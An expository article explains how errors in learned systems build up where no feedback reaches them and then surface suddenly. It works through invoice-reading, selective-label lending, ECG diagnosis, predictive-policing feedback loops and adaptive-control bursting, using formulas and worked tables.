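# Errors that build up where a learned system gets no feedback, and the sudden failures that follow

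## What it means for errors to build up unobserved

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes more from examples than from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, credit scores, medical risk models and chatbots are all learned systems. Such a system improves where someone or something catches and corrects its errors, but errors that nobody notices can continue for years, and sometimes become more frequent, while every figure in the operator's reports looks good. These errors often come to light suddenly, because the surroundings change, new users arrive, or a process that searches for high-scoring outputs finds some that the score rates wrongly.

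Developers build a learned system from training data, which are examples that an algorithm uses to set the model's internal numbers. They hold back other examples as test data and use the error rate on those to predict how the model will do in real use, or deployment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes this sequence for machines such as self-driving cars. The paper adds independent testers before deployment and continued monitoring afterward, because the machine's environment keeps changing.

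Feedback is any information about whether an output was right that reaches the system or its operators, such as a user's correction, a patient's later diagnosis or the result of an audit. It is usually plentiful before deployment and scarce afterwards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that learns from one distribution of data and then works on another, where its developers have many examples with known answers from the first and few or none from the second. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for those answers. In the paper's example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings transcribes noisy ones badly and often assigns high confidence to the wrong transcription. There is still no settled way to gather feedback after deployment. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, recorded repeated calls for guidance on methods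 such as field studies and incident monitoring.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of each of the three main kinds.

- Changed inputs (covariate shift): a model trained on younger patients meets older ones, while the relation between a patient's features and the outcome stays as it was.
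- Changed outcome rates (label shift): a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, with the same symptoms at both.
- A changed relation between the two (concept shift): doctors revise a treatment protocol, and patients with the same features now have different outcomes.

Mixtures of these are more common than not in healthcare, according to Butler and colleagues.

The kinds of shift differ in how much an operator can see without feedback. New inputs show up in the input logs. A change in outcome rates usually alters the mix of inputs too, which leaves some trace. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can leave the inputs exactly as they were, so that only the outcomes reveal it. Amodei and colleagues point out that many methods for correcting a shift assume this relation has stayed constant, that nobody can test the assumption without outcomes, and that it can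 lead to silent failures.

Analysts can notice a shift in a model's inputs and still misjudge its cause. Butler and colleagues imagine a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that loses accuracy at a second hospital. Analysts see that the inputs differ and apply importance weighting, which gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the new patients. This hardly helps, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the same patient produces different readings on each. The right remedy was to calibrate the measurements.

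A system can also be wrong from its first day, without any shift, because coverage is poor. Coverage is the extent to which the available data include the situations the system may meet. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector that fails to learn a rare sign because only a few training images contain it.

### The unobserved region

The unobserved region is the set of inputs, situations or actions for which the system and its operators do not learn whether the output was wrong. It differs from the set of unfamiliar inputs. A weather forecast for a record heatwave is an unfamiliar case, but everyone knows by the next evening whether it was right. When a bank turns down an applicant, it never finds out whether that person would have repaid, even if the application was entirely ordinary. This is a case of selective labels, where outcomes are recorded only if an earlier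 decision let the case through.

An error counts as unobserved if it never reaches a person in a form they can act on, even if the system logged it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in a production AI agent system, counts at least 28 occasions when an error signal existed but did not reach anyone in such a form. Errors recorded as successes also count as unobserved, as when a hurried clerk approves a plausible but wrong amount.

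*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines a failure as undetected if every measurement in place returns a value that it would also return for a healthy system. The paper distinguishes incidental blindness, where the available signals would reveal the failure but nobody has set up the check, from structural blindness, where no function of those signals could reveal it. The distinction matters for the budget because an operator can fix incidental blindness by installing a known monitor, while structural blindness requires a new source of information, such as people who judge the outputs directly.

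Bajaj classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small, comes from one independent researcher, and includes only failures that somebody eventually found. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that runs language models, argues that issue trackers and reliability figures under-represent silent failures because most deployments have no way to notice them. The 53% therefore suggests that silent failures are not rare, but it is not a reliable estimate of their share of all failures.

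### Splitting the error in two

Exposure is the share of real use that falls in the unobserved region. Hidden error is the system's error rate, or the size of its errors, inside that region, and observed error is the same quantity everywhere else. For error rates, the total is a weighted average:

total error = (1 − exposure) × observed error + exposure × hidden error

The total error rate is (1 − exposure) × observed error + exposure × hidden error, where exposure is the share of outcomes that are missing. This is the law of total probability applied to missing outcomes, which the economist Charles Manski uses as a starting point in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). The data show how many outcomes are missing and what the recorded ones look like, but contain no information about the missing ones. Without further assumptions, the hidden error rate could therefore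 be anything from 0% to 100%, and the total lies between (1 − exposure) × observed error and that figure plus the exposure.

Ordinary metrics measure only observed error. Accuracy on a test set, the rate of user corrections and the share of reversed decisions all come from cases in which somebody knew the right answer. An operator who quotes such a figure for the whole system is assuming, usually without saying so, that hidden error equals observed error. Manski shows that assumptions of this type yield a single number and that the data can never refute them. The assumption may still be true, and hidden error can even be lower than observed error, for instance where people send only difficult cases for checking.

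A hypothetical example shows how the formula works over time. A company uses a model to read amounts and account codes from invoices. Clerks check the English invoices as they pay them and find errors in 1%. Portuguese invoices make up 1% of the total and go straight into the accounts, because none of the clerks reads Portuguese. The model gets 40% of them wrong. Later the Portuguese suppliers move to a new invoice layout, and this unobserved error rate doubles to 80%. Then the company buys a Portuguese subsidiary, and the share of all its invoices that are in Portuguese rises to 30%.

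| Situation | Exposure | Hidden error | Error the clerks measure | True total error | Range the data alone allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 40% | 1% | 1.39% | 0.99% to 1.99% |
| After the new layout | 1% | 80% | 1% | 1.79% | 0.99% to 1.99% |
| After the purchase | 30% | 80% | 1% | 24.7% | 0.7% to 30.7% |
| After the purchase, had the layout stayed the same | 30% | 40% | 1% | 12.7% | 0.7% to 30.7% |

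The clerks' figure is 1% in every row. When the hidden error doubled, the true total rose by 0.4 percentage points, or 400 extra mistakes in 100,000 invoices. After the purchase, the same doubling accounted for 12 points, or 12,000 mistakes. Before the purchase, anyone judging the Portuguese problem by the harm it was doing would have correctly called it negligible.

The last column changes only when the exposure changes. The company could have seen that far more was now at stake by counting its Portuguese invoices, even without knowing whether the model had read any of them correctly.

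### Why the failure looks sudden

A sudden failure is a sharp rise in harm or measured error after a period of apparently normal performance. In the invoice case, this can happen in three ways.

A failure may be sudden because hidden error has grown past a threshold. Suppose the share of wrong payments to the Portuguese suppliers grows gradually, and the suppliers put up with it until more than half are wrong, then all complain in the same week. The true total error rate at that moment is about 1.5%, which would hardly stand out even if someone were measuring it. At 1% exposure, growth in hidden error alone can never push the total above 1.99%, so the threshold must be in the patience of the people affected or the size of a single loss. The ceiling applies to error rates but not to monetary losses, since one misread invoice can cost as much as the accounts department allows.

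Errors can also grow abruptly. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets from hospitals, airlines, finance and weather. They trained each model on a year of data, tested it on later data, and repeated this 20,000 times with random dates. Quality declined with time since training in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models worked well for a long period and then deteriorated sharply, although the researchers had picked datasets without abrupt changes. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. In other combinations, the median error stayed low while the spread between good and bad cases widened, so the median alone would not have shown the decline. Because the researchers had the true outcome for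 every prediction, they could show that errors grew, but they did not measure how often operators miss this. Their results still give reason to doubt that a model will stay accurate just because its data look steady.

A jump in exposure can cause a sudden failure even if the model's underlying errors have not grown. If the suppliers had kept their old layout, the purchase of the subsidiary would still have raised the true error from 1.39% to 12.7%, with the model reading each kind of invoice as well as before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar case at the AI company Anthropic. A fault had been sending 0.8% of one model's requests to the wrong servers, and in August 2025, after a routine change in how the company spread its traffic, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour.

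A failure that looks sudden may be an old one that was only recently measured. If the company hires an auditor who reads Portuguese, a 40% error rate will first appear in its records on the day of the audit, but the rate may have been 40% since the model was installed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a small example from April 2026. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from a new instruction to a coding assistant, and then a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop.

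These routes can combine, and together they may add more error than the sum of what each would add alone. In the invoice case, the true error rose by 23.3 points from first to last. The purchase alone would have added 11.3 points and the new layout alone 0.4. The remaining 11.6 points arose only because both happened, so it makes little sense to attribute them to one or the other.

### Hidden errors that do not grow

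An error can be hidden without growing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) calls a fault dormant until some input or condition activates it and it produces an error. Even then, the error may do no harm, because the system may never need the part of its state that contains it. A dormant fault can remain for years without getting worse. For example, Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes a compiler bug that surfaced when engineers removed a workaround that had accidentally masked it.

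So the phrase "errors built up" describes a change over time, and each such claim needs at least two measurements of hidden error, taken at different times on comparable cases. If the cases aren't comparable, a change in the mix of cases inside the unobserved region can look like growth. For example, if the auditor's first sample is mostly printed invoices and the second is mostly handwritten ones, the measured error rate may double with no change in the model or in either kind of invoice. A plausible mechanism also helps, such as the world moving away from the training data or the system learning from its own mistakes, but it shows only that errors could have built up.

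The work of judging or running such a system has a natural order. The first step is to find the unobserved region, because nobody can measure or watch cases that nobody has identified. The second is to check whether the system's updates, its optimisation or its own earlier mistakes are making the hidden error grow, which affects how long any estimate stays valid. The third is to estimate how large and how frequent the hidden failures might be. Testing then replaces assumption with evidence from cases whose outcomes would normally go unrecorded. While the system runs, monitoring tracks the exposure, so that the operator can respond to a jump like the one from 1% to 30% without waiting for damage. Diagnosis comes last, after a failure, and goes far better if the operator kept records from the earlier steps.

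## Finding the cases in which the system never learns that it was wrong

Before collecting any new data, an operator can find many of the cases where the system gets no feedback by listing each decision it makes and each way that decision can be wrong. For each error, the operator asks who would notice it, how soon, and whether the report would reach the people who train or evaluate the system. Each error needs its own entry, because a decision often gets good feedback when it is wrong in one direction and none when it is wrong in the other.

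| Decision and error | Who would notice | How soon | Does the report reach training or evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a loan that the borrower fails to repay | The collections department | Months or years | Yes, as a recorded default |
| Rejects an applicant who would have repaid | Nobody | Never | No |
| Blocks a genuine card payment as fraud | The customer | Minutes | Only if the call centre passes complaints on |
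| Lets a small fraudulent payment through | The customer, if they read the statement | Weeks, or never | Only if the customer disputes it |

A customer whose payment is wrongly blocked will notice within minutes, but the developers may never hear of it. A fraud that nobody disputes is worse, because it enters the training data as a genuine payment, and retraining then teaches the model to let similar frauds through. Staff who fill in the last column from memory will tend to describe how error reports are supposed to reach the developers, so the bank should also take a few known errors from each row and trace where the reports went. It can then count the decisions in each row, such as the number of rejected applicants, to see how many could be wrong without the developers finding out.

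Inventories easily leave out the cases where the system did nothing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used model from Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients, and staff could see when an alert was false. An outside validation found that it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Staff have no alert to question when the model misses a patient, so somebody has to check the later diagnoses of patients it did not flag.

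### Missing, late and unreliable feedback

A system can lack feedback for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy. Sometimes the system's own decision prevents the feedback. If a bank rejects a loan applicant, for example, waiting will not show whether that person would have repaid. The bank has to change some of its decisions, for instance by approving a few applicants at random as an audit sample, or find other information about the people it rejected.

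Sometimes feedback is only delayed. A company that buys houses at a model's valuation, as Zillow did, learns how wrong the valuation was when it sells the houses. Recent decisions belong to the unobserved region until their outcomes are due, and they make up a larger share of all decisions when the company grows fast. If a lender's loans take a year to go bad and the total number it has made doubles every year, then at any time it has outcomes for only half of them.

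Cases where the people giving feedback cannot recognise the error are harder to spot, because the inventory still lists a named person and a prompt report. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that observational data alone cannot reveal biased labels. If doctors record a disease less often in one group of patients, the group may be healthier or the doctors may be missing cases, and the records look the same either way. Finding out which is true may take a planned experiment, a closer check of some records, or a comparison with another health outcome.

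The same problem arises when an organisation records a stand-in for what it cares about. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses readmissions to measure quality of care. Even complete and prompt readmission figures omit errors that do not bring the patient back. The inventory should therefore also note where each label comes from. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks dataset makers to document who chose the labels and how they produced them, and to flag any that rest on individual discretion or on a stand-in.

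### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) formulates the general problem of a decision that determines whether its own outcome becomes known. In its bail example, the court finds out whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant before trial. Similarly, a lender finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. In medicine, the decision is often whether to order a test, and a doctor who sends a patient home without one may never learn that the patient was ill.

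Judges, lenders and doctors choose cases based on their own predictions rather than at random, so the recorded outcomes are not a fair sample. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that users want to know how likely an outcome is for a given person, while a model trained on these records estimates how likely it is for someone whom a human has already selected. Common corrections assume that every case had a real chance of entering the records. If no judge would ever release a certain kind of defendant, that chance is practically zero, and the records contain no outcomes on which to base a correction.

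Decision-makers may also act on information that isn't in the data. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) argues that this is likely both for judges and for loan applicants who decide whether to accept a lender's terms. Two defendants may have identical files, and the judge may release only one because of how they behaved in court. The released defendant's later behavior is then a poor guide to what the jailed one would have done.

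Selective labels distort evaluation as well as training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based on recorded outcomes may overstate true accuracy, and so could lead to a wrong assessment of whether a system meets the EU AI Act's accuracy requirement.

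Some measures cannot detect a failure at all. Equality of opportunity, a common test of fairness in lending, checks whether the lender accepts the same share of the applicants who would repay in each group. But the lender can observe repayment only among the applicants it accepted. If it computes the test from them alone, the share is 100% in both groups, because everyone in the calculation was accepted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the measured gap is always zero, however many good applicants from one group the lender rejects.

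Lakkaraju and colleagues offered a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some human decision-makers being more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed, so their outcomes are on record. The method can compare a model with human judges even if the judges used private information. But once a bank replaces its loan officers with one model and one cut-off, nobody below the cut-off gets a loan, and the bank loses this source of evidence.

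### Retraining on accepted applicants

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study a model that accepts every applicant above a fixed cut-off and then retrains on the outcomes. They prove, with an example small enough to check by hand, that training on the accepted applicants alone can push the model as far from the right answer as its settings allow.

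Every applicant in the example would repay. The applicants differ in a single feature, x, which is −1 for nine-tenths of them and 1 for the rest. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum. It gives each applicant a score, θx, and a predicted probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The lender accepts anyone with a score of at least 0, or a predicted probability of at least 50%. Training chooses the θ with the lowest average loss. For an applicant who repays, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability, so it is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

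Suppose first that the lender knew everyone's outcome. The average loss would be:

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this expression is the predicted probability for the x = 1 group minus 0.1. Because θ is never below 0, that probability is never below 0.5. The slope is therefore always positive, and the loss is lowest at θ = 0. Every applicant then has a score of 0 and the lender accepts them all, which is the right decision.

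Suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0. It rejects the applicants with x = −1 because their scores are negative. It records outcomes only for the x = 1 group, all of whom repay. The loss on that group is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining drives θ to its maximum. The table shows what happens as θ rises to a maximum of 5.

| θ | Predicted repayment, x = 1 | Predicted repayment, x = −1 | Loss on accepted applicants | Loss on all applicants |
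|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the right value) | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.13 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.01 | 4.51 |

The lender sees a loss that keeps falling and borrowers who always repay. Its exposure is 90%, its observed error rate is 0% and its hidden error rate is 100%, so nine decisions in ten are wrong. Each error gets larger during retraining, but the error rate stays the same because the lender rejects the same people at θ = 1 as at θ = 5. If the lender later relaxed its cut-off to a 10% chance of repayment, it would accept the x = −1 group at θ = 2 but still reject them at θ = 5.

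The example has no distribution shift, and the applicants do not react to the model. It is contrived in one respect, since a model with a single parameter cannot represent the fact that everyone repays. A model with an added constant could, but another version of that model would fit the accepted applicants just as well and still reject the rest, and there would be no way to choose between them from those applicants' records. The proof shows how badly retraining can go wrong, but not how often it does.

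### A worst-case loss for rejected applicants

The lender still knows the features of the people it turned away. Valdrighi and colleagues make use of them by putting an interval around each rejected applicant's probability of repayment, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. Accepted applicants keep their actual loss. Each rejected applicant gets a worst-case loss, which is at least as high as the expected loss could be for any probability inside the interval. The expected loss changes in a straight line as the probability of repayment changes, so its highest value must be at l or at u. The method uses a smooth formula that always lies above both:

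worst-case loss = L₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

Here L₀ is the loss if the applicant fails to repay, and Δ is the loss if the applicant repays, minus L₀. The lender trains on the combined loss, deploys the model, collects the new outcomes and repeats.

An interval from 0 to 1 is always valid, because it assumes nothing. In the example above, it would lower θ from its maximum to log(10/9), or about 0.105. The prediction for the x = −1 group would rise to 47%, close to the 50% of the right model but still below the cut-off. The wide interval would therefore correct the model's false confidence here, but the lender would still reject nine-tenths of its applicants and learn nothing about them. If the lender had good reason to believe that at least one in nine of these applicants would repay, the same formula would give θ = 0 and the lender would accept everyone.

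The method comes with a guarantee about its distance from the model that full information would produce. For a logistic model such as this one, a single round of robust retraining differs from a round with all the outcomes by at most:

(R/γ) × the average interval width over all applicants, counting accepted applicants as zero

R is the largest size an applicant's list of features can have, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. Over many rounds the applicants may also change in response to the model, for example when a loan improves someone's credit score. Valdrighi and colleagues measure the strength of this response with a number η, which must be below 1. The long-run distance from the stable point is then at most the largest one-round gap divided by 1 − η. The stable point is the model that already fits the population it brings about, so retraining with full information would leave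 it unchanged. They do not prove that robust retraining settles down, and a stable model can be far from the best one.

The guarantee can be too loose to give a useful number. In the example with a maximum of 5, no two values of θ can be more than 5 apart, but with an interval from 0 to 1 the formula allows a gap of about 135. The guarantee is more useful as a guide to what a lender can improve, because the limit shrinks when the lender rejects fewer people or narrows the intervals.

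Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the intervals for rejected applicants' chances of repaying by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances. Two applicants' chances can differ by at most a constant, L, times the distance between their features. A rejected applicant who closely resembles past borrowers then gets a narrow interval around those borrowers' repayment rate, while one who resembles no past borrower keeps a wide interval. The lender cannot work out L from accepted applicants alone, because two patterns of repayment can agree on all of them and differ on everyone else. It needs expert judgement, or outcomes from applicants it accepted at random.

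Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 100,000 applicants, credit scores based on US data and 400 rounds of retraining. With the correct L of 0.15, the average interval for rejected applicants soon narrowed to about 0.1 and ended at 0.08. The model ended 0.212 from the stable point, closer than with any of the other methods tested. Training only on accepted applicants left the model further away, and using accepted applicants from three rounds at a time hardly helped. A standard correction that assumes everyone has some chance of acceptance failed completely.

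Wider intervals increased the distance but barely reduced accuracy. When L was 50% too high, the distance rose to 0.282. Estimating L from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants gave 0.287, nearly twice the true value, which raised the distance to 0.363 but the loss by only 0.001. Setting L to half its true value gave the smallest distance, 0.159, but the guarantee may then fail because the true probability can lie outside the interval. The simulation was an easy test, because repayment depended only on features that the model could see, which is rarely true when people make the decisions.

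### When doctors know more than the model

Problems can arise in medical testing when the decision to test a patient depends on information the model does not have. Statisticians have long known a version of this problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Confirming the syndrome requires catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, which doctors order only for patients they already suspect of having it.

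The main data came from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. Doctors catheterised the patient within ten days in 2,437 visits, and in 65,854 others they ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The researchers took three existing ECG models and trained them further on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass operation within ten days. Receiving either treatment served as a stand-in for the diagnosis. Untested patients had no such label, so the researchers checked which of them had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days.

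They also trained models on ECGs from 13,589 patients at a hospital in Chongqing, all of whom had had their coronary arteries examined. These records distinguished the subtypes of the syndrome. Some subtypes, such as a complete blockage of an artery, usually show on an ECG, but unstable angina can occur with a normal one.

The table gives each model's AUROC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

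| What the model learned to predict | Tested patients: stent or bypass | Untested patients: cardiovascular event within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (three models) | 0.740 to 0.770 | 0.381 to 0.478 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Complete blockage of an artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

A developer who could see only the tested patients would have chosen one of the three models in the top row, all of which did worse than guessing on untested patients. The model for blocked arteries looked mediocre on tested patients but was the best of these models on untested ones. The model for unstable angina ranked untested patients almost in reverse order of risk. Of the tenth it scored as safest, 34.3% had an event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored as most at risk.

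A hypothetical example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose that 10% of patients have a form of the disease that never shows on an ECG, and that this form is equally common among patients with normal and abnormal ECGs. Doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. When the ECG is normal, they rely on symptoms and blood tests to decide whom to test, and they test 90% of the patients who have the invisible form and 10% of those who do not. Half of the tested patients with a normal ECG have the invisible form, compared with about 1% of the untested ones.

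Suppose also that another 30% of patients with an abnormal ECG have a visible form of the disease, and that nobody with a normal ECG does. Among tested patients, the disease rate is then 50% for those with a normal ECG and 40% for those with an abnormal one, so a model trained on them correctly learns that a normal ECG means higher risk in this group. Among untested patients, the rate is 1% with a normal ECG and 40% with an abnormal one, so the model ranks them in the wrong order.

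In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, this reversal occurred only when testing was selective and some cases did not show on the ECG. When testing was as selective as the simulation allowed, the model ranked untested patients worse than chance once these invisible cases made up about 35% to 40% of the disease. More data would not have helped, because the simulated model already estimated risk perfectly among tested patients. Inverse-probability weighting based on the ECG alone left the AUROC at 0.378. Weights that also used the doctors' extra information raised it to 0.638, as did training the model only on the visible form of the disease.

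The evidence from real patients is harder to interpret than the simulation. The researchers had to use a different outcome for the untested patients, a cardiovascular event within 30 days, which is not the same as a missed diagnosis. The unstable-angina model ranked these events worse than chance even among catheterised patients, with an AUROC of 0.402, so selective testing in that hospital cannot explain the whole reversal. The pattern was similar for deaths within 30 days, which can be detected without catheterisation. All three models in the top row scored below 0.5 on deaths among the untested. The study makes a strong case for checking a model on people outside the testing pathway, using an outcome that becomes known without the test.

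### A loop that amplifies a small difference

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers then record the crimes they discover, and the software uses those records for its next predictions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls, where each ball stands for a recorded crime and its colour for the area. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in, but crimes in the other area that day add nothing to the urn.

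If both areas have the same crime rate, the records never show it. Each area's share of the balls settles at a value that depends on the starting mix and on luck, because an officer who spends 70% of the time in one area will find about 70% of the crime there. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second area, because its higher rate adds slightly more balls per visit, and more balls lead to more visits.

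That result describes the very long run. In an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour, the split would take about 300,000 recorded crimes to move from 50:50 to roughly 33:67. Larger differences and limited memory speed this up. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with data from Oakland, California, starting from 609 recorded incidents in one area and 379 in another and deleting 1% of the balls each day. Estimates of drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but its share went to 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it, even when these reports were given half the weight.

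The researchers then simulated PredPol, a commercial program in use at the time. Its predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right rates, so its failure was less regular than the urn's. They proposed correcting the data that goes into the program and leaving the program unchanged. Before entering the data, the police would discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover in an area that gets 90% of the patrols, and 10% of those in an area that gets 10%. This cancels the effect of the extra patrols, and in the simulations the predictions then fluctuated around the correct rates.

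The correction assumes that the crimes officers discover and residents report reflect the true crime rate in each area. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption and say their remedy may not work without it. If officers overlook offences in one area and record every minor one in another, discarding records in proportion to patrols preserves that bias. The correction also needs some patrols in every area, because an area without patrols has no officer-discovered crimes to reweight.

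Evidence from real deployments does not separate the effects of a feedback loop from those of other causes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 finding that PredPol, a predictive policing program, disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A feedback loop could produce that pattern, but so could biased crime records that predate the software. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know how the predictions changed from one update to the next.

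## Checking whether repeated updates make hidden errors grow

Many learned systems keep changing after deployment. A lender retrains its credit model every quarter, an autopilot revises its settings many times a second, and a company corrects individual facts in a chatbot. Each update fits the model to new feedback. Where there is no feedback, the update can make the model worse, or leave it unchanged while the world changes. Measured error can stay low in either case, as it did for the lender that retrained only on applicants it had accepted. To find out whether hidden error is growing, an operator has to check how the updates affect the model in cases that supplied no feedback.

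Engineers have analysed this problem since the 1980s in adaptive control, the design of controllers that adjust their own settings while they run. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) trace the field to the 1950s need for autopilots that could handle a wide range of flying conditions. By the early 1980s, researchers had realised that the standard update rules could fail if the controller's model left out part of the real process, such as an outside disturbance.

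### Persistent excitation, drift and bursting

An adaptive controller contains a simple model of the process it controls, with a few adjustable numbers called parameters. It predicts the next measurement, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction error. A measurement can correct only the parameters that affected the prediction. Persistent excitation is the condition that the inputs keep varying enough to determine every parameter.

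Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, give the standard definition for a model that predicts a measurement as φᵀθ, where θ is the list of parameters and φ is the list of signals that multiply them. The signals are persistently exciting if they stay bounded and there is a window length T and a positive number k such that, from every starting time t:

∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ over the window from t to t + T ≥ k × the identity matrix

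The condition requires the data in every window to provide at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of parameters. It fails in their example, where the two signals are sin t and −sin t. The prediction is then (θ₁ − θ₂) sin t, so the data determine only the difference between the parameters. Parameters of 1 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101 and 100. If both signals later equal 1, the prediction is 1 with the first pair and 201 with the second.

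Parameter drift is slow movement of the parameters in a direction that the current inputs hardly test. Noise and small disturbances can cause it, because the update rule treats them as information about the parameters. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) say that the resulting slow instability does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

Drift can end in a burst, in which the output swings violently for a short time and then settles. In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, Anderson (1985) showed that several widely used algorithms can behave this way and suggested more varied input signals as the remedy.

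### A controller that hits its target with the wrong parameter

Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, demonstrates the mechanism with a process that has one output, y, and one control input, u:

real process: y(t+1) = θ₀·y(t) + a + u(t)

controller's model: y(t+1) = θ·y(t) + u(t)

The model omits the constant a, which might come from a slightly misaligned actuator. The controller wants the output to equal a target, y₀. It has an estimate, θ̂, of the parameter θ₀ and chooses u(t) = y₀ − θ̂(t)·y(t), which would hit the target in one step if the model were right. It then updates the estimate:

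θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + γ·y(t)·e(t) / (α + y(t)²)

Here e(t) is the prediction error, γ sets the speed of learning, and α limits the correction when the output is near zero. The controller always chooses u so that its prediction equals the target. The prediction error is therefore also the amount by which the output misses the target.

Suppose θ₀ = 1.5, a = 0.9, α = γ = 0.1 and the target is 1. If the estimate starts at the correct value of 1.5, the output is 1.9, because the model omits a. The update rule treats this miss as an error in θ̂ and raises θ̂ until the output reaches the target, which happens at θ̂ = θ₀ + a/y₀ = 2.4. The prediction error is then zero, but θ̂ is 0.9 too high. Feedback has moved the estimate away from the true value because the error in θ̂ cancels the missing constant as long as the output is 1.

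This resting point is stable if small deviations from it die out. Linearising the equations around it gives the condition:

a < y₀ − γy₀³ / (2(α + y₀²))

For a target of 1, the limit is about 0.95, so the controller with a = 0.9 is barely stable. For a target of 0.5, the limit falls to about 0.48 and the same controller is unstable. The estimate would settle at 3.3 at that target, but the output becomes unstable before the estimate gets there. Each step multiplies a deviation in the output by θ₀ − θ̂. Once the estimate passes 2.5, this factor is below −1, so the deviation grows and changes sign at every step.

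The table shows what happens if someone changes the target from 1 to 0.5 at step 0.

| Step | Output | Estimate θ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 2.46 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 2.53 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.52 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 2.65 |
| 9 | 0.24 | 2.63 |
| 12 | 1.38 | 2.70 |
| 13 | −0.26 | 2.65 |
| 14 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| 17 | 0.18 | 2.23 |
| 22 | 1.07 | 2.50 |

The output hits the new target at step 1 by coincidence. The estimate θ̂ passes 2.5 at step 4, and the output's swings grow until step 14. By then they are large enough for the update rule to correct the overestimate, and θ̂ falls to 2.23. The swings shrink, θ̂ climbs again, and a second burst follows, with a peak of 1.57 at step 30.

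Only the target changed at step 0. The parameter error of 0.9 was already there, but no measurement at a target of 1 could have revealed it. Holding the output at 1 shows only that θ₀ + a = 2.4. Holding it at 0.5 as well would show that 0.5θ₀ + a = 1.65, and the two equations together give θ₀ = 1.5 and a = 0.9. The controller could use this information only if its model included the term a.

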